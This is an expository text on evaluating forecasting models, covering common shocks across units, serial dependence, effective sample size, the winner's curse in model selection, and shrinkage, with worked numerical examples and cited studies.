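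Even with equal loadings, a large shock makes each unit's loss differential noisier, because squaring an error of λf + u produces a cross term, 2λfu. Suppose both models have a loading of 1 and independent noise with variance 1. The standard deviation of one unit's differential is 2 when the factor is zero and 8.7 when the factor is 3. But this extra noise is independent across units, so averaging over 10,000 units reduces even the larger standard deviation to 0.09.

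Qu and colleagues simulate this case. In one design, units share both group shocks and a global shock, and the two forecasters' errors follow different factors. The naive test then rejects wrongly even more often than it does with group shocks alone. In a variant where the factors are identical for the two forecasters, the naive test's false rejection rate exceeds 10 percent only in the shorter panels, about the same as for a test that allows for dependence between units. The remaining excess comes from serial correlation, which the simulations also include.

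### Better in the long run, worse in most periods

With unequal loadings, the model with the lower loss in most periods can have the higher expected loss. Suppose model 1 has a loading of 1 and a noise variance of 1. Model 2 uses an early indicator, such as card payments, that captures a fifth of each shock but adds its own errors, so its loading is 0.8 and its noise variance is 1.2. The factor is a standard normal draw each period, so its average square is 1. Model 1 then has an expected loss of 1 + 1 = 2 and model 2 has 0.64 + 1.2 = 1.84, which makes model 2 better by 0.16.

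| Size of the factor | Expected loss, model 1 | Expected loss, model 2 | Model 1 minus model 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.20 | −0.20 |
| 0.5 | 1.25 | 1.36 | −0.11 |
| 1 | 2.00 | 1.84 | 0.16 |
| 2 | 5.00 | 3.76 | 1.24 |
| 3 | 10.00 | 6.96 | 3.04 |
| Long-run average | 2.00 | 1.84 | 0.16 |

The expected differential in a period is 0.36f² − 0.2, which is negative whenever the factor is between −0.745 and 0.745. A standard normal variable falls in that range about 54 percent of the time, so model 1 has the lower expected loss in most periods. Its advantage is never more than 0.2, but its disadvantage can be much larger when the factor is far from zero.

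Suppose an analyst tests both models on 10,000 units in one calm period, with a factor of 0.5. The expected differential is −0.11. If the two models' noise terms are independent, one unit's differential has a standard deviation of about 2.6, so the average over 10,000 units has a standard error of 0.026. The t-statistic is slightly above 4 in favour of model 1. This finding is correct for that period, and more units would strengthen it, but it is wrong as a forecast of which model will do better in future.

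Testing on more periods helps, but slowly. The period component in this example has a standard deviation of 0.51, about three times the long-run difference of 0.16 between the models. Even with unlimited units, the analyst would need about 41 independent periods for that difference to reach two standard errors. With only eight periods, the worse model would score better almost one time in five. A short test is most likely to mislead if it includes no violent period, and a single violent period can differ sharply from the rest, as 2009 did in the county study.

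The hypothesis that two models are equally accurate on average is easy to confuse with the hypothesis that they are equally accurate given what happened. The first means that their expected losses are the same over all the periods that might occur, and the second that they are the same in the period that did occur, with its particular shock. If model 2's noise variance rises from 1.2 to 1.36, both models have a long-run loss of 2, so they are equally accurate on average. But the expected loss differential in a period is then 0.36f² − 0.36, which is zero only when the factor f is 1 or −1. In the calm period with a factor of 0.5, 10,000 units would give a t-statistic near 10 in favour of model 1.

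A single cross-section, meaning many units observed in one period, can test the hypothesis about that period, but it can test the hypothesis about the average over periods only if the common shock cancels out. An early version of the work by Qu and colleagues, from 2019, contained both kinds of test and showed how to split forecast errors into exposure to common factors and a part specific to each unit. This split shows why one model forecast better than another. If model 1 has less unit-specific error but a larger loading on the common factors, its advantage will disappear in a year with large common shocks.

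In a 2023 companion paper, *Comparing Forecasting Performance in Cross-Sections*, Qu and colleagues apply this approach to company earnings forecasts by analysts at six brokerage firms. The units are the companies, and two brokerages that cover the same companies can be compared within one reporting period. Company profits all depend on the state of the economy, so the loadings matter. Suppose one brokerage's analysts cut their forecasts early when demand weakens, while another's follow each company's accounts more closely. The first brokerage would look better in a downturn and the second in a quiet quarter. From a test on one quarter, a client could learn which brokerage did better in that quarter. To choose one for next year, the client would also need to know whether the two had similar exposure to the economy, or to see many more quarters.

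### What a large cross-section cannot supply

Economists who estimate how people behave face the same limit. *Estimation with Aggregate Shocks* (Hahn, Kuersteiner and Mazzocco, 2018) shows that estimates from a large cross-section are generally wrong when the people in it made decisions under shared uncertainty. An aggregate shock in that paper is a common factor in the factor model.

Their simplest example concerns risk aversion, or how much people dislike uncertain returns. Each household divides its income between a safe asset and a risky one. The return on the risky asset is a market return, which is the same for everyone in a given year, plus a part specific to the household. More risk-averse households hold less of the risky asset, so an economist can work out risk aversion from how much the risky asset pays on average above the safe one, how variable its return is, and what share of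 income households put into it.

Now suppose the economist has data on a huge number of households in a single year and ignores aggregate shocks. The data give the household share accurately. But the average return across households is close to that year's market return, not to the long-run average, and the spread of returns across households contains only the household-specific part. The risk that the market itself might fall, which every household took into account, does not appear in the data. As the number of households grows, the estimate settles at

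true risk aversion × (this year's excess return / expected excess return) × (total variance / household-specific variance)

where the excess return is the market return minus the safe rate.

Suppose the safe rate is 2 percent, the expected market return is 6 percent, and the market and household-specific variances are equal. In a year when the market returns 10 percent, the estimate settles at four times the true value. In a year when it returns −4 percent, the estimate settles at minus three times the true value, as if households enjoyed risk. Averaged over all possible years, the estimate is twice the true value. Adding more households from the same year can make the economist more certain of a wrong estimate.

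A common remedy is to add time dummies, which are separate intercepts for each period, but Hahn and colleagues show that these generally do not solve the problem. A time dummy captures the shock that occurred, but the households were responding to the range of shocks that could have occurred, and one period's data contain no information about that range. Similarly, regressing loss differentials on a dummy for each quarter gives a precise estimate of δ + b_t for every quarter, but adding more regions cannot separate δ from b_t.

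Their solution is to combine the cross-section with a long time series of aggregate data. In the portfolio example, the economist estimates the mean and variance of the market return from many years of market data and uses them in the household model. Both kinds of data are necessary, because market returns alone contain no information about how much of their income households invest. The same shocks can affect both data sets, so the two sets of estimates may be related. Hahn, Kuersteiner and Mazzocco (2024), in *Central Limit Theory for Combined Cross Section and Time Series*, develop a theory of standard errors that allows for this.

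Hahn and colleagues also simulated a larger model, in which people choose how much education to get and whether to work, and wages depend on the state of the economy. When they ignored aggregate shocks in the estimation, their estimate of risk aversion was between five and six times too large. The combined method performed well when the time series was long enough.

The same idea can help with the two-model example. Suppose the analyst observes the factor and has thousands of units in each of only two test periods, with factors of 0.5 and 1.5. The average differentials will be close to −0.11 and 0.61, and these two points are enough to recover the relationship 0.36f² − 0.2. If 60 years of data on the factor show that its square averages 1, the long-run difference is 0.36 − 0.2 = 0.16, which is correct even though neither test period gave it. The method needs an observable factor and loadings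 that stay the same, and the analyst cannot check either condition with two periods. The method also cannot allow for a kind of shock absent from the 60 years.

Hahn and colleagues also describe an exception. An economist can use repeated cross-sections alone to estimate how much output firms get from an extra unit of labour or capital, provided that the time dummies interact with a flexible function of each firm's investment and capital. The interaction is needed because a shock changes how investment responds to productivity, as well as shifting the average. The exception works because the quantity being estimated does not depend on how variable the shocks are.

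In forecast comparison, differences between units are quantities of this kind. Suppose 100 of the 200 regions are urban and 100 are rural, and the analyst wants to know whether the candidate's advantage is larger in the urban ones. Subtracting one group's average from the other's removes any quarterly component that affects both groups equally. The standard error of the difference is 1.0 point with 200 regions and 0.32 with 2,000. A wide panel can therefore show where a model works better, even if it is too short to show whether the model is better overall. If shocks affect urban and rural regions differently, the subtraction does not remove the component, and estimating the difference precisely also requires more quarters.

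### Whether taking differences removes the shocks

An analyst might object that this exaggerates the problem. Common shocks dominate forecast errors, but an unforeseen recession raises both models' losses. Subtracting one loss from the other should remove most of the shared part, especially if the models use the same data and make similar forecasts.

The objection is partly right, and a little algebra shows how far. The difference between two squares is the product of their difference and their sum, so under squared error

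loss differential = (second forecast − first forecast) × (sum of the two errors)

A shock that moves every outcome by s adds 2s to the sum of the two models' errors for each unit. Under squared-error loss, if the forecasts were fixed beforehand, the shock changes that period's average loss differential by 2s times the average gap between the two forecasts. It therefore cancels out if the gaps average to zero across units, but not if one model's forecasts are higher for every unit.

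This explains the differential of 4.64 in the earlier recession example, where the gap was −0.4 and growth fell 5.8 points short: 2 × (−5.8) × (−0.4) = 4.64. Even a gap of −0.1 in every country would have produced 1.16. Analysts can calculate the average gap before the outcomes arrive and so see whether a surprise in either direction would decide the comparison.

Absolute error limits the effect because the difference between two absolute errors can never exceed the gap between the forecasts. The same recession would add 0.4 instead of 4.64. The shock still favours the lower forecast in every country, but a deeper recession does not increase that advantage.

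Similar forecasts therefore reduce the period component, but they also reduce the noise, since each unit's differential contains the gap as well. The correlation between units depends on how large the shared part is relative to the noise, and with many units, removing most of the shared part is not enough. In the running example, the period component accounts for less than 4 percent of the variance of a loss differential, so subtraction may already have removed nearly everything the models had in common. Even so, the rows count as only 185 independent ones. Halving the component's standard deviation to 2 points raises that to 539. With 200 regions, a shared part with a standard deviation of only 1.4 points, or half a percent of the variance, is enough to double the variance of the score. As a rule of thumb, an analyst can ignore the correlation between units only if it is well below 1/N,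 a limit that is stricter for wider panels.

Akgun and colleagues note that the OECD's growth projections for 2007 to 2012 were systematically too high, and that the IMF's tended to be too high as well. Subtracting one forecaster's losses from the other's should remove much of this shared error, but six common factors remained in the loss differentials, and tests firmly rejected independence between countries. The objection that differencing leaves nothing shared therefore does not hold in general.

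However, these factors barely changed the overall comparison. The naive test statistic for the average difference between the IMF and the OECD was 0.06, and the statistics that allowed for common factors were only slightly smaller. The factors pushed countries in opposite directions, so their effects probably largely cancelled out in the average. The average difference was also so close to zero that neither kind of test could have found it significant.

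An analyst can check for shared shocks by averaging the loss differentials over all units in each period and seeing how much the averages vary. In the running example, the quarterly averages would have a standard deviation of 1.4 points if the rows were independent, but the actual figure is 4.2. A gap that large will usually be visible even in eight quarters, but a smaller shared component may not be. If a shared component doubles the variance of the score, the standard deviation of the quarterly averages rises only from 1.4 to 2.0, and with eight quarters a test at the 5 percent level would miss it more than half the time. Finding no sign of shared shocks in a short panel is therefore weak evidence that there are none.

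## Serial dependence: why consecutive periods repeat one another

In the example of the 20 equal models, the standard error of 1.5 points assumes that each quarter's period component is unrelated to the previous quarter's. But conditions that favour one model this quarter often favour it next quarter too, so eight consecutive quarters contain less information than eight unrelated ones.

Overlapping horizons, persistent shocks and regimes can all cause serial dependence. Horizons overlap when an analyst makes long-range forecasts at short intervals, so the same surprise affects several forecasts. A shock can cause dependence when its effects last for several periods and the model is slow to adjust. A regime is a long spell in which one kind of model does well. For example, a rule that extrapolates the latest trend might do well during a steady expansion. The analyst can work out the effect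 of overlap from the forecasting calendar, but has to estimate persistence from the data, and a regime may last longer than the test period.

### The effective number of periods

Let ρ_k (rho) be the correlation between the period components of two quarters that are k quarters apart. Among T quarters there are T − k such pairs, and each positively correlated pair adds to the variance of the average. Adding up the pairs gives

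effective number of periods = T / (1 + 2Σ(1 − k/T)ρ_k)

where the sum runs from k = 1 to T − 1. This is the number of independent periods that would give an equally precise average. It equals T when all the correlations are zero.

Suppose the correlation is 0.5 between adjacent quarters and halves with each further quarter (first-order autocorrelation of 0.5). For eight quarters, the terms (1 − k/8)ρ_k are 0.44, 0.19, 0.08 and so on, and sum to 0.75. The denominator is then 2.5, so the eight quarters are equivalent to about 3.2 independent ones. This raises the period term in the variance of the score from 16/8 = 2 to 16/3.2 = 5. The regional noise still contributes 0.25 if it is independent over time, so the standard error is √5.25, or about 2.3 points, instead of 1.5.

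| First-order autocorrelation | 8 quarters are worth | Standard error | 32 quarters are worth | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.0 | 1.50 | 32.0 | 0.75 |
| 0.3 | 4.7 | 1.91 | 17.6 | 0.99 |
| 0.5 | 3.2 | 2.29 | 11.1 | 1.22 |
| 0.8 | 1.7 | 3.15 | 4.1 | 1.98 |

With an autocorrelation of 0.8, eight years of quarterly data give a less precise score than two years of independent quarters. Dependence also makes a score look more precise than it is, because analysts often judge precision by how much the quarterly averages vary, and consecutive quarters that resemble each other vary little. With an autocorrelation of 0.5, dividing the standard deviation of the eight quarterly averages by √8 gives a standard error of about 1.35 points, when the true figure is 2.3.

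The Sharpe ratio, which investors use to compare assets, is an asset's average return divided by the standard deviation of its returns. *Quantifying the Risk-Return Tradeoff in Forecasting* (2026) applies the ratio to the gains of one forecast over another. When the gains have no serial correlation, the usual test statistic is the ratio multiplied by a factor that depends on sample size. When the gains persist from one period to the next, the test statistic is lower than the ratio implies, because a run of similar gains is weaker evidence than the same gains scattered over time.

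### Forecasts with overlapping horizons

Suppose a retailer forecasts sales for the next four quarters at the start of every quarter. The January and April forecasts both cover April through December, so an unexpected summer slump makes both too high. If each forecast error is the sum of four independent quarterly shocks of equal size, the errors of forecasts made one quarter apart share three of the four shocks and have a correlation of 0.75. The correlation falls to 0.5 for forecasts made two quarters apart, 0.25 for three, and zero for four.

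For normally distributed errors, the correlation between squared errors is the square of the correlation between the errors themselves, which gives 0.5625, 0.25 and 0.0625. The weighted sum is 0.72 and the denominator 2.44, so eight origins carry about as much information as 3.3 independent ones. The same figure applies to a comparison of two models if the period component is proportional to the squared shock, as in the earlier example with loadings of 1 and 0.8. If one model's forecasts are instead higher than the other's by a constant amount, the loss differential varies linearly with the shock. The correlations are then 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25, and eight origins are equivalent to about 2.4 independent ones.

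An analyst could avoid the overlap by keeping every fourth origin, but that would leave only two of the eight forecasts. Keeping all eight and counting them as 3.3 independent forecasts makes better use of the data.

Overlap is the easiest kind of dependence to correct for because it ends at a known distance. Even the best possible forecast made h periods ahead has errors correlated up to h − 1 periods apart, and many analysts allow for exactly that much. *Forecasting in the Fog* (2026), which compares machine-learning forecasts with the Phillips curve, an equation linking inflation to unemployment, uses a standard adjustment for serial correlation, a Newey–West-type correction, of this length. The correction is enough if overlap is the only source of dependence. But Shin and Schor (2026), in *ForeComp*, point out that correlation can extend further when forecasts are not optimal, when a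 model is misspecified, or when analysts estimate its parameters from past data.

### Shocks that persist

How long forecast errors persist depends on the model as well as on the events being forecast. In a year-long recession, a model that starts from the latest data may be far off only in the first quarter, while a model that forecasts the long-run average will be wrong in all four.

*Testing for equal predictive accuracy with strong dependence* (Coroneo and Iacone, 2024) compares a simple autoregressive model's forecasts of euro-area inflation from 2010 to 2020 with two naive benchmarks: the average of the previous ten years and a constant 2 percent, the inflation target. The table gives the correlation between each method's squared errors in adjacent quarters.

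| Horizon | Autoregressive model | Ten-year average | Constant 2 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 quarter | −0.09 | 0.85 | 0.86 |
| 2 quarters | 0.30 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| 4 quarters | 0.69 | 0.87 | 0.86 |
| 8 quarters | 0.73 | 0.88 | 0.86 |

Forecasts one quarter ahead do not overlap, so overlap does not explain the correlations in the top row. Inflation was below 2 percent for most of the period, so the benchmarks made much the same mistake each quarter. The autoregressive model adjusted to each new figure, and its losses were almost unrelated from one quarter to the next. In the autoregressive column, the correlation rises with the horizon, as expected when forecasts overlap.

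One quarter ahead, the autoregressive model's mean squared error was 0.14, compared with 0.97 for the ten-year average and 1.42 for the constant. But the difference was not significant in the standard test of equal accuracy, because the benchmarks' losses were persistent, which made the loss differential persistent too. If the correlations between the ten-year average's losses keep fading as they do over the first four quarters, the 44 quarters are equivalent to between five and six independent ones.

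Showing that a good forecast beats a bad one can be harder than showing that it beats a nearly equal one. In simulations by Coroneo and Iacone with 50 periods, one version of the test detected a real difference 82 percent of the time when the predictor behind the forecasts had no persistence. The rate fell to 48 percent when the predictor had a first-order autocorrelation of 0.5, and to 12 percent at 0.75. Part of this drop occurs because persistence in their design also makes the loss differential more variable. For model selection, a naive reference model is convenient but may leave very few independent periods for judging the candidates.

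### Eight wins in one spell

A candidate that beats the reference model in all eight test quarters looks dependable, because the chance of this is 1 in 256 if the two models are equally good and the quarters are independent.

Now suppose that conditions favour one model or the other in spells. The two models are still equally good in the long run, but whichever is ahead in one quarter has a 0.9 probability of staying ahead in the next, so a spell lasts ten quarters on average. The candidate wins the first quarter with probability 0.5 and all eight with probability 0.5 × 0.9⁷, or about 0.24. The eight wins may well reflect a single spell of favourable conditions.

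The same eight wins would be much stronger evidence if the quarters were five years apart. Spells almost always change several times in five years, so a model that is only as good as the reference has about a 1 in 236 chance of winning all eight, close to the figure for independent quarters. Eight consecutive wins are only about four times as likely from a candidate that always wins as from one that is equal to the reference, while eight wins five years apart are about 236 times as likely.

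Checking that the candidate won in both halves of the test period does not solve this. If a model is only as good as its rival but won all four quarters of the first year, it has a 66 percent chance (0.9⁴) of winning all four quarters of the second, compared with 6 percent if the quarters were independent.

Qu and colleagues suggest one way regimes could arise. A central bank may know more than private forecasters about the state of the economy, and this knowledge may be more useful during a financial crisis than in normal times. The IMF's brief advantage over private growth forecasters in 2008 fits this pattern.

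Shin and Schor's results for the U.S. Survey of Professional Forecasters show that whether a forecast significantly beats a benchmark can depend on the decade tested. They compared the survey's unemployment forecasts four quarters ahead with a rule that predicts no change. From 1987 to 1996, the survey was significantly better however much serial correlation the test allowed for. From 1997 to 2006, the difference was significant only when the test allowed for none. The survey may still have had an advantage in the second decade, since a test on 40 dependent quarters can easily miss a real one. But an analyst with only the first decade's data would have seen no sign of this uncertainty.

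Some methods don't assume that the average loss differential is constant. Smetanina and a co-author estimate how its mean and variance change over time, then rank the models on those estimates. An analyst with eight quarters cannot do this reliably, because a single spell gives no information about how long spells last or how often they end.

### Estimating dependence from a few periods

Calculating the effective number of periods requires the autocorrelations, which are hard to estimate well from short series. The usual estimate is too low on average. *A comparative simulation study of AR(1) estimators in short time series* (Krone, Albers and Timmerman, 2015) gives its bias as roughly −(1 + 4φ)/T, where φ is the true first-order autocorrelation and T is the number of observations. The formula is an approximation for long series, but it also works well for short ones. With six observations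 and a true autocorrelation of 0.9, it predicts a bias of −0.77, and the bias in simulations was −0.73.

With eight quarters and a true autocorrelation of 0.5, the estimated autocorrelation is biased by −0.375 and averages 0.125. An analyst who used 0.125 would treat the eight quarters as equivalent to 6.4 independent quarters instead of 3.2 and put the standard error at about 1.65 points instead of 2.3.

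Better estimators reduce the bias but remain imprecise. In trial simulations by Krone and colleagues with ten observations and a true autocorrelation of 0.5, a Bayesian estimator averaged 0.38 with a standard deviation of 0.25. They judged that every method performed poorly at that length. Testing for autocorrelation first and correcting only if the test finds some doesn't solve the problem, because Solanas, Manolov and Sierra (2010), in *Lag-one autocorrelation in short series*, found that such tests are unlikely to detect real autocorrelation in series of fewer than 20 observations.

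The usual correction can even produce a negative variance, which is impossible. It adds the estimated covariances between nearby periods to the variance, and a few noisy estimates can bring the total below zero. Harvey, Leybourne and Whitehouse (2017), in *Forecast Evaluation Tests and Negative Long-run Variance Estimates in Small Samples*, simulated eight forecasts made four periods ahead. The estimated variance was negative in 18 to 28 percent of their simulations, depending on the strength of the serial correlation, and in up to 42 percent for forecasts six periods ahead. In the four-period case, a test using a version of the correction that always gives a positive variance rejected a true hypothesis 23 to 34 percent of the time, when it should have done so 10 percent of the time.

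Longer series help only gradually when dependence is strong. Qu and colleagues simulated forecast errors with an autocorrelation of 0.8 and applied two tests from Akgun and colleagues that correct for serial correlation. At a nominal 5 percent level, the tests rejected a true null hypothesis about 25 percent of the time with 50 periods and 11 to 13 percent of the time with 1,000.

Resampling does not avoid the problem either. It measures uncertainty by drawing many new panels at random from the original one, but if the analyst redraws only the regions, every new panel contains the same eight quarters. In *Inference in Panel SVARs with Two-Way Dependence*, Empting, Öztürk and colleagues (2026) studied panel models in which several variables influence one another over time. When they resampled only the units, such as regions, their confidence intervals contained the true value much less often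 than they should have. When they resampled the units together with blocks of consecutive periods, the intervals contained it about as often as they should. However, a test period of eight quarters contains few blocks to draw from.

When the test period is this short, it is safer to calculate the standard error for several plausible autocorrelations, as in the table for 8 and 32 quarters, than to rely on one estimate of the autocorrelation. Longer records of similar forecasts can show which values are plausible.

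### Why a good model does not guarantee independent periods

A good model's forecast errors should show little serial dependence, because if this quarter's error helped to predict next quarter's, the model could use it to improve the forecast. A correctly specified model therefore makes one-step errors with no serial correlation. Qu and colleagues likewise expect forecast errors to be far less persistent than the economic variables, at least under squared-error loss. The one-quarter-ahead errors of the autoregressive model for euro-area inflation fit this expectation. If both models in a comparison are this good, eight quarters may provide nearly as much information as eight independent observations.

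But the argument covers only one-step errors, because forecasts over longer horizons overlap. It also applies to the errors of a single model, whereas a comparison depends on the difference between two models' losses. That difference can be persistent if the benchmark is poor, even if the other model is perfect.

Losses can be serially correlated even when errors are not. Harvey and colleagues note that volatility clustering, the tendency of large errors to follow large errors of either sign, adds autocorrelation to the loss differential. In the earlier example with loadings of 1 and 0.8, the expected differential in a period was 0.36f² − 0.2, where f is the common shock. Suppose that f has a variance of 0.25 in calm spells and 1.75 in turbulent ones, and that each spell continues into the next quarter with a probability of 0.9. One quarter's shock does not help to predict whether the next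 will be positive or negative, so the shocks have no serial correlation. The squared shocks, however, have an autocorrelation of 0.12 in adjacent quarters, which declines by a fifth with each further quarter. This is too small to detect in a short test period, but it means that eight quarters provide only about as much information as five independent ones.

Estimating a model can also create dependence. In one set of simulations by Shin and Schor, the outcome is random noise around a constant, and the two competing one-step forecasts are zero and the average of the last 25 to 175 observations. That average changes very little from one period to the next, so its error persists and the loss differential is correlated over almost the whole length of the window. At one step, this barely affected the original, uncorrected test, which had a false rejection rate of 4.7 percent in 75 periods at a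 nominal 5 percent. At 12 steps, where the horizons also overlap, the rate was 16 percent even though the test allowed for the overlap.

Regimes can make losses dependent without any change in volatility. Suppose a model uses credit growth as a predictor, which is informative in some years and useless in others. The model will beat its rival in the informative years and lose in the rest, although its errors may have no serial correlation in either. An analyst who tested both models' errors for serial correlation might then find none and treat eight quarters from one informative spell as eight separate trials.

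## Picking the best of many models

An analyst tests 20 candidate models over eight quarters and keeps the one with the best score. If all 20 are exactly as good as the reference model, the winner has no true advantage, but its score will almost always show one. A candidate's lead is its test score with the sign reversed, so a lead of 3 points means that its average loss was 3 points below the reference model's.

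### Why the best score is too good

Each candidate's score is unbiased, and its lead would average zero if the analyst repeated the test over many different eight-quarter periods. But the best score is biased, because luck helps decide which candidate has it. Suppose there are two candidates with no skill, and luck independently gives each a lead of +1 or −1 with equal probability. The better of the two leads by +1 unless both are unlucky, which happens one time in four, so its average lead is 3/4 − 1/4 = 0.5.

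The same happens with normally distributed errors. If Φ(x) is the probability that one candidate's lead is below x standard errors, the probability that all M independent candidates' leads are below x is Φ(x)^M. Under this distribution, the largest lead averages 0.56 standard errors for two candidates and 1.87 for 20. Arbuzov (2026), in *Decision System Engineering*, a general model of how errors pass through selection procedures, gives the winner's overstatement as this average times the standard deviation of the error. For equally good models, this overstatement is all of the selection optimism.

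The table applies it to the running example, using the standard errors from the earlier sections. These are 0.51 points if the rows were independent, 1.50 with common shocks, and 2.29 if the shocks also have an autocorrelation of 0.5.

| Candidates | Expected best lead, in standard errors | Rows independent | Common shocks | Common shocks and serial dependence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
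| 2 | 0.56 | 0.29 | 0.85 | 1.29 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 0.59 | 1.74 | 2.67 |
| 20 | 1.87 | 0.95 | 2.80 | 4.28 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 1.28 | 3.76 | 5.75 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 1.65 | 4.86 | 7.43 |

An analyst who treats the rows as independent would expect the best of 20 candidates to lead by 0.95 points through luck alone. With common shocks, the average lead from luck is 2.8 points, and with serial dependence as well it is 4.3. Many organisations would switch models for a 4 percent improvement on the reference model, but here the best of 20 candidates with no real advantage would show about that much on average.

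Going from 20 to 1,000 candidates raises the optimism by only about three quarters, while going from the naive standard error to one that allows for both kinds of dependence multiplies it by 4.5. But the count should include every version the analyst scored on the test quarters, and repeated tuning (see the next section) can make it much larger than 20.

Adding regions barely reduces the expected best lead under common shocks, which falls only from 2.80 to 2.64 points even with unlimited regions. Arbuzov found the same kind of floor in a leaderboard of 20 equally good AI models, each scored by a jury of other models. Judges with similar tastes are like regions that share a quarter's shock. A single judge overstated the winner's quality by 2.09 units on Arbuzov's scale. Ten judges with unrelated tastes cut this to 0.66, but ten judges whose tastes had a correlation of 0.9 cut it only to 1.07,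 and no number of such judges could bring it below 0.89.

With common shocks and no serial dependence, the winner's lead falls between 1.8 and 3.8 points in 80 percent of cases. An analyst who used the naive standard error would call any lead above 1.0 point significant, and at least one of the 20 candidates would exceed that threshold more than 99 percent of the time.

### Candidates that resemble one another

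These figures assume that the errors in the 20 candidates' leads are independent, but in practice they seldom are. All the leads are measured against one reference model, so a quarter that goes badly for the reference makes every candidate look better. Even if the errors in the models' average losses were independent and the same size, any two candidates' leads would have a correlation of 0.5. The correlation would be higher for candidates that are versions of one algorithm with different settings.

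Let ρ be the correlation between any two candidates' leads. Each lead is then the sum of a part shared by all 20 candidates and a part specific to that candidate, which has a standard deviation of √(1 − ρ) standard errors. The shared part averages zero and doesn't affect which candidate wins, so the expected best lead is √(1 − ρ) times what it would be if the leads were independent.

With a correlation of 0.5, the 2.80 points fall to 1.98. With a correlation of 0.9, they fall to 0.89, about the same as from picking the better of two independent models. An analyst who compares 20 near-copies of one model therefore faces much less selection optimism than one who compares 20 different methods.

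However, the winner's score can still be inaccurate when the candidates are similar. At a correlation of 0.9, the shared part has a standard deviation of 1.42 points. If the test period was bad for the reference model, all 20 candidates may lead it by 2 points because of the same piece of luck, so their leads are not 20 independent confirmations. The shared part also matters if the analyst switches only when the best candidate is ahead, because the analyst is then also choosing between the candidates and the reference. Even if all 20 candidates were identical and no better than the reference, their lead would average 1.2 points when the analyst switched.

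### When some candidates really are better

Real differences between models reduce the problem, because the best model is then chosen more often. Smith and Winkler (2007), in *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"*, simulated a choice among three options whose estimated values had errors with a standard deviation of 1. When the options were equal, the chosen one fell short of its estimate by 0.85 on average. When the true values were 1 apart, the best option was chosen 73 percent of the time and the average shortfall was 0.54. When they were 2 apart, the shortfall was 0.21. Their 2006 article had mistakenly given the 0.54 figure as 0.22, so the shortfall shrinks more slowly than it reported.

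*Valuing Winners* (2026), on randomised experiments, separates several definitions of the winner's curse, which can give different results when the candidates differ in true value. One compares the winning estimate with the true value of the best option, and another compares it with the true value of the option chosen. Selection optimism is the second, because the chosen model will make the forecasts. Suppose two candidates have true leads of 0 and 2 points, and their estimates have independent errors with a standard error of 1.5. The analyst picks the better model 83 percent of the time, and the winner's measured lead averages 2.2 points. That is only 0.2 above the better model's true lead, but 0.5 above the true lead of the chosen model, which averages 1.7 because the analyst sometimes picks the wrong one.

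The analyst also needs to know how much of a particular lead to believe. Suppose that true leads vary across candidates with a standard deviation of τ (tau) around an average of zero, and that test scores add an error with standard error s. The variance of the measured leads is then τ² + s², of which only τ² comes from real differences. If both are normally distributed, the expected true lead is the measured lead multiplied by the real share,

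shrinkage factor = τ² / (τ² + s²)

With a τ of 1 point, a candidate that leads by 4 points should be expected to do this well in new quarters:

| Assumption about the test | Error variance, s² | Shrinkage factor | Expected true lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rows independent | 0.26 | 0.79 | 3.2 |
| Common shocks | 2.25 | 0.31 | 1.2 |
| Common shocks and serial dependence | 5.25 | 0.16 | 0.6 |

An analyst who treats the rows as independent expects the selected model to keep four fifths of its lead, but on average it will keep less than a sixth. If the models' errors are independent of one another and τ and s are known, the calculation needs no further correction for the 19 models that were not selected, because it already uses the winner's score and the other scores contain no information about the error in it.

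Choosing the model with the best score is still sensible. With both kinds of dependence and a τ of 1, the best-scoring of 20 models has an average measured lead of 4.7 points and a true lead of 0.75. A model picked at random would have an average true lead of zero, and the truly best of the 20 would average 1.87. *Valuing Winners* also predicts that uncorrected scores will perform well for someone who only wants to pick the best option. The correction matters when the size of the lead affects the decision. Suppose a new model must be at least 2 points more accurate to justify retraining staff and rebuilding software. A measured lead of 4.7 points then seems to justify the switch, but a true lead of 0.75 does not.

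The formula also depends on the candidates' average performance. *SAGE* (2026), which optimises the prompts given to AI models through successive experiments, shrinks each winning result towards the average of all the results instead of towards zero. Its cumulative gain before this correction was 29.4 percent, and the shrinkage was substantial because the noise was larger than the real differences between versions. The average can matter more than the noise. Suppose the average new candidate trails an established reference model by 2 points. A candidate with a measured lead of 4 points is then 6 points above the average candidate. With a shrinkage factor of 0.16, its expected true lead is −2 + 0.16 × 6 ≈ −1.0 points, so the analyst should expect it to do worse than the reference model.

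In practice the analyst has to estimate τ, usually by subtracting the error variance from the variance of the measured leads. In the example with both kinds of dependence, the measured leads have a variance of about 6.25, and subtracting 5.25 correctly leaves 1. Subtracting the naive 0.26 leaves 6.0, so the analyst would conclude that the candidates differ greatly in skill, compute a factor of 0.96 and expect a 4-point lead to shrink only to 3.8. This is worse than the 3.2 in the table because the naive standard error now distorts the estimate of τ as well as the factor.

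### Why selection favours exposed models

So far every candidate has had the same standard error. If some are more exposed to common shocks, their scores vary more, so the best score is more likely to be one of theirs.

Suppose none of the 20 candidates has a true lead, but the period component has a standard deviation of 2 points for ten steady candidates and 6 points for ten exposed ones. Over eight independent quarters, with the same regional noise as before, the standard errors are 0.87 points for the steady candidates and 2.18 points for the exposed ones. The winner is one of the exposed ten about 94 percent of the time. An exposed candidate would also nearly always have the worst score, but the analyst selects only the best.

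Shrinkage can correct for this if the analyst applies a separate factor to each model. With a τ of 1, the factor is 0.57 for a steady candidate and 0.17 for an exposed one. A steady candidate that leads by 1.5 points has an expected true lead of 0.86, and an exposed one that leads by 4 points has one of 0.70, so the analyst should prefer the steady one. The analyst must estimate each model's exposure, and eight quarters are barely enough to do so.

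Which exposed model wins depends on the shock in the test period. As in the growth example, a recession favours the models with the lowest forecasts, and an unexpected boom would favour those with the highest. If the test period contains a recession, the analyst is likely to choose the most pessimistic model, and its pessimism will not help in ordinary years.

### Betting on one event

Some forecasters are exposed to a shock because they have in effect bet on how it turns out. Paleka and colleagues imagine a system forecasting American politics and economics for 2025 in September 2024, when many of the answers depend on who wins that November's presidential election. An honest forecaster estimates each probability under both results and averages the two. A forecaster who mainly wants to rank first has a better chance if they pick one result and answer every question as if it were certain.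 They quote the winner of a 2022 forecasting contest, who admitted choosing answers to maximise the chance of winning rather than the accuracy of each one.

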